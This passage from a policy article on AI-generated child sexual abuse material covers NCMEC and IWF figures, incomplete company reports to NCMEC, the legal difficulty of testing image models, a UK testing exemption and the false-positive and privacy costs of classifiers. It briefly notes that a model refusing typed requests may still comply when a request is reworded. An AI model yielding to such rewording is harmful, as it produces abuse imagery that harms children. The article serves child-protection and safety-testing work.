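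NCMEC has other evidence that the problem is growing. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, and it knows of more than 275 identified victims of such material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The IWF's count also depends on how and where its analysts search, but a change in one company's reporting can't explain the increase.

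### Reports that investigators can't use

To act on a report, the police need to know at least roughly where the offence happened. More than 10% of the reports that companies sent in 2025 lacked that information. NCMEC names twelve companies that omitted it from more than half of their reports. The twelve include Amazon AI Services, X.AI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. According to NCMEC, Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

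Amazon's reports were the extreme case. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they contained neither the file nor its hash. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes Amazon's reply that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the company would lack the information to make its reports actionable. Amazon has a point, because a picture collected from the public web doesn't come with a user's name. But its software had to compute a hash to find a match, so it is hard to see why the company couldn't include the hash.

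Amazon also told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. NCMEC learned of this only in January 2026, after receiving more than 2,000 of these reports a day in the first half of 2025. Amazon wanted to avoid missing anything, and the law encourages such caution because companies can be punished for failing to report CSAM they know about. But NCMEC's staff then have to deal with useless reports alongside those about children in immediate danger.

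Companies also rarely tell NCMEC that an image is AI-generated. They labelled just over 11,000 files this way from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified about 14 times as many. OpenAI's classifier could narrow this gap if the companies that use it include its results in their reports to NCMEC.

### Testing a model for this ability

A company can test whether its model will explain lock-picking by asking it to. If the company tests an image model by asking for CSAM and the safeguards fail, the tester may have created an illegal image. Good intentions don't necessarily protect the tester, and US law has no general exemption for this kind of research.

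Developers have to test a model without generating abuse material. They can check whether it refuses typed requests for the material while image generation is switched off, or whether it will produce nudity of adults. But a model that passes the first test may still comply with a reworded request, and the second test gives only weak evidence of whether the model could produce sexual images of children.

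OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that American states clarify that their CSAM laws cover AI-generated and digitally altered images. It also recommends that those laws encourage safety work by responsible providers. Legislators can't easily do both without an exception for testing, because a broader definition of CSAM covers more of what a tester might accidentally produce.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Authorised testers could find weaknesses before a model's release, instead of waiting for images to appear online. The proposal didn't require testing, so developers could still skip it.

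Outside researchers can't lawfully assemble their own collection of abuse images to check OpenAI's results for the classifiers. OpenAI's model card calls for shared, independent tests of these tools, and ROOST has begun research on their accuracy.

### Privacy and wrongful accusations

A provider has to scan everyone's pictures to find the few that are abusive. Hash matching intrudes the least because, with a strict matching threshold, software rules out nearly all innocent pictures without anyone seeing them. A classifier evaluates the content of every picture, and some of those it flags will be private photographs that a stranger then looks at. OpenAI's customers can't opt out of this entirely, because the company keeps images that its classifier flags as possible CSAM even under zero data retention.

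False positives can do more damage here than anywhere else in moderation, because they may lead to a police investigation. ROOST notes that a classifier's precision on a test set can differ greatly from its precision on real traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of CSAM images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. More than 99.9% of its flags would be correct on a test set that is half CSAM, but only about 8% would be correct on a service where one upload in 100,000 is CSAM.

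The main safeguard is for a trained person to review each flag before the provider reports it. OpenAI requires the ability to do this for access to its classifier, and in its guidance it tells developers to keep humans involved and record each incident. Amazon's false positives show what can happen without review, although they probably didn't lead to anyone being accused, because the reports didn't name any users. The same error rate would have been far more dangerous in scans of customers' uploads.

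Human reviewers can still mistake an innocent photo for abuse material. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his young son's groin at a nurse's request. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. A reviewer who saw only the picture could not have known that it was for a doctor.

When a provider detects CSAM, it would be safer to report it and close the user's account without first asking for an explanation, then restore the account promptly if the police clear the user. Microsoft usually asks for an explanation before closing accounts when it confirms other kinds of abuse, but with CSAM that could prompt an abuser to destroy evidence while a child is still in danger.
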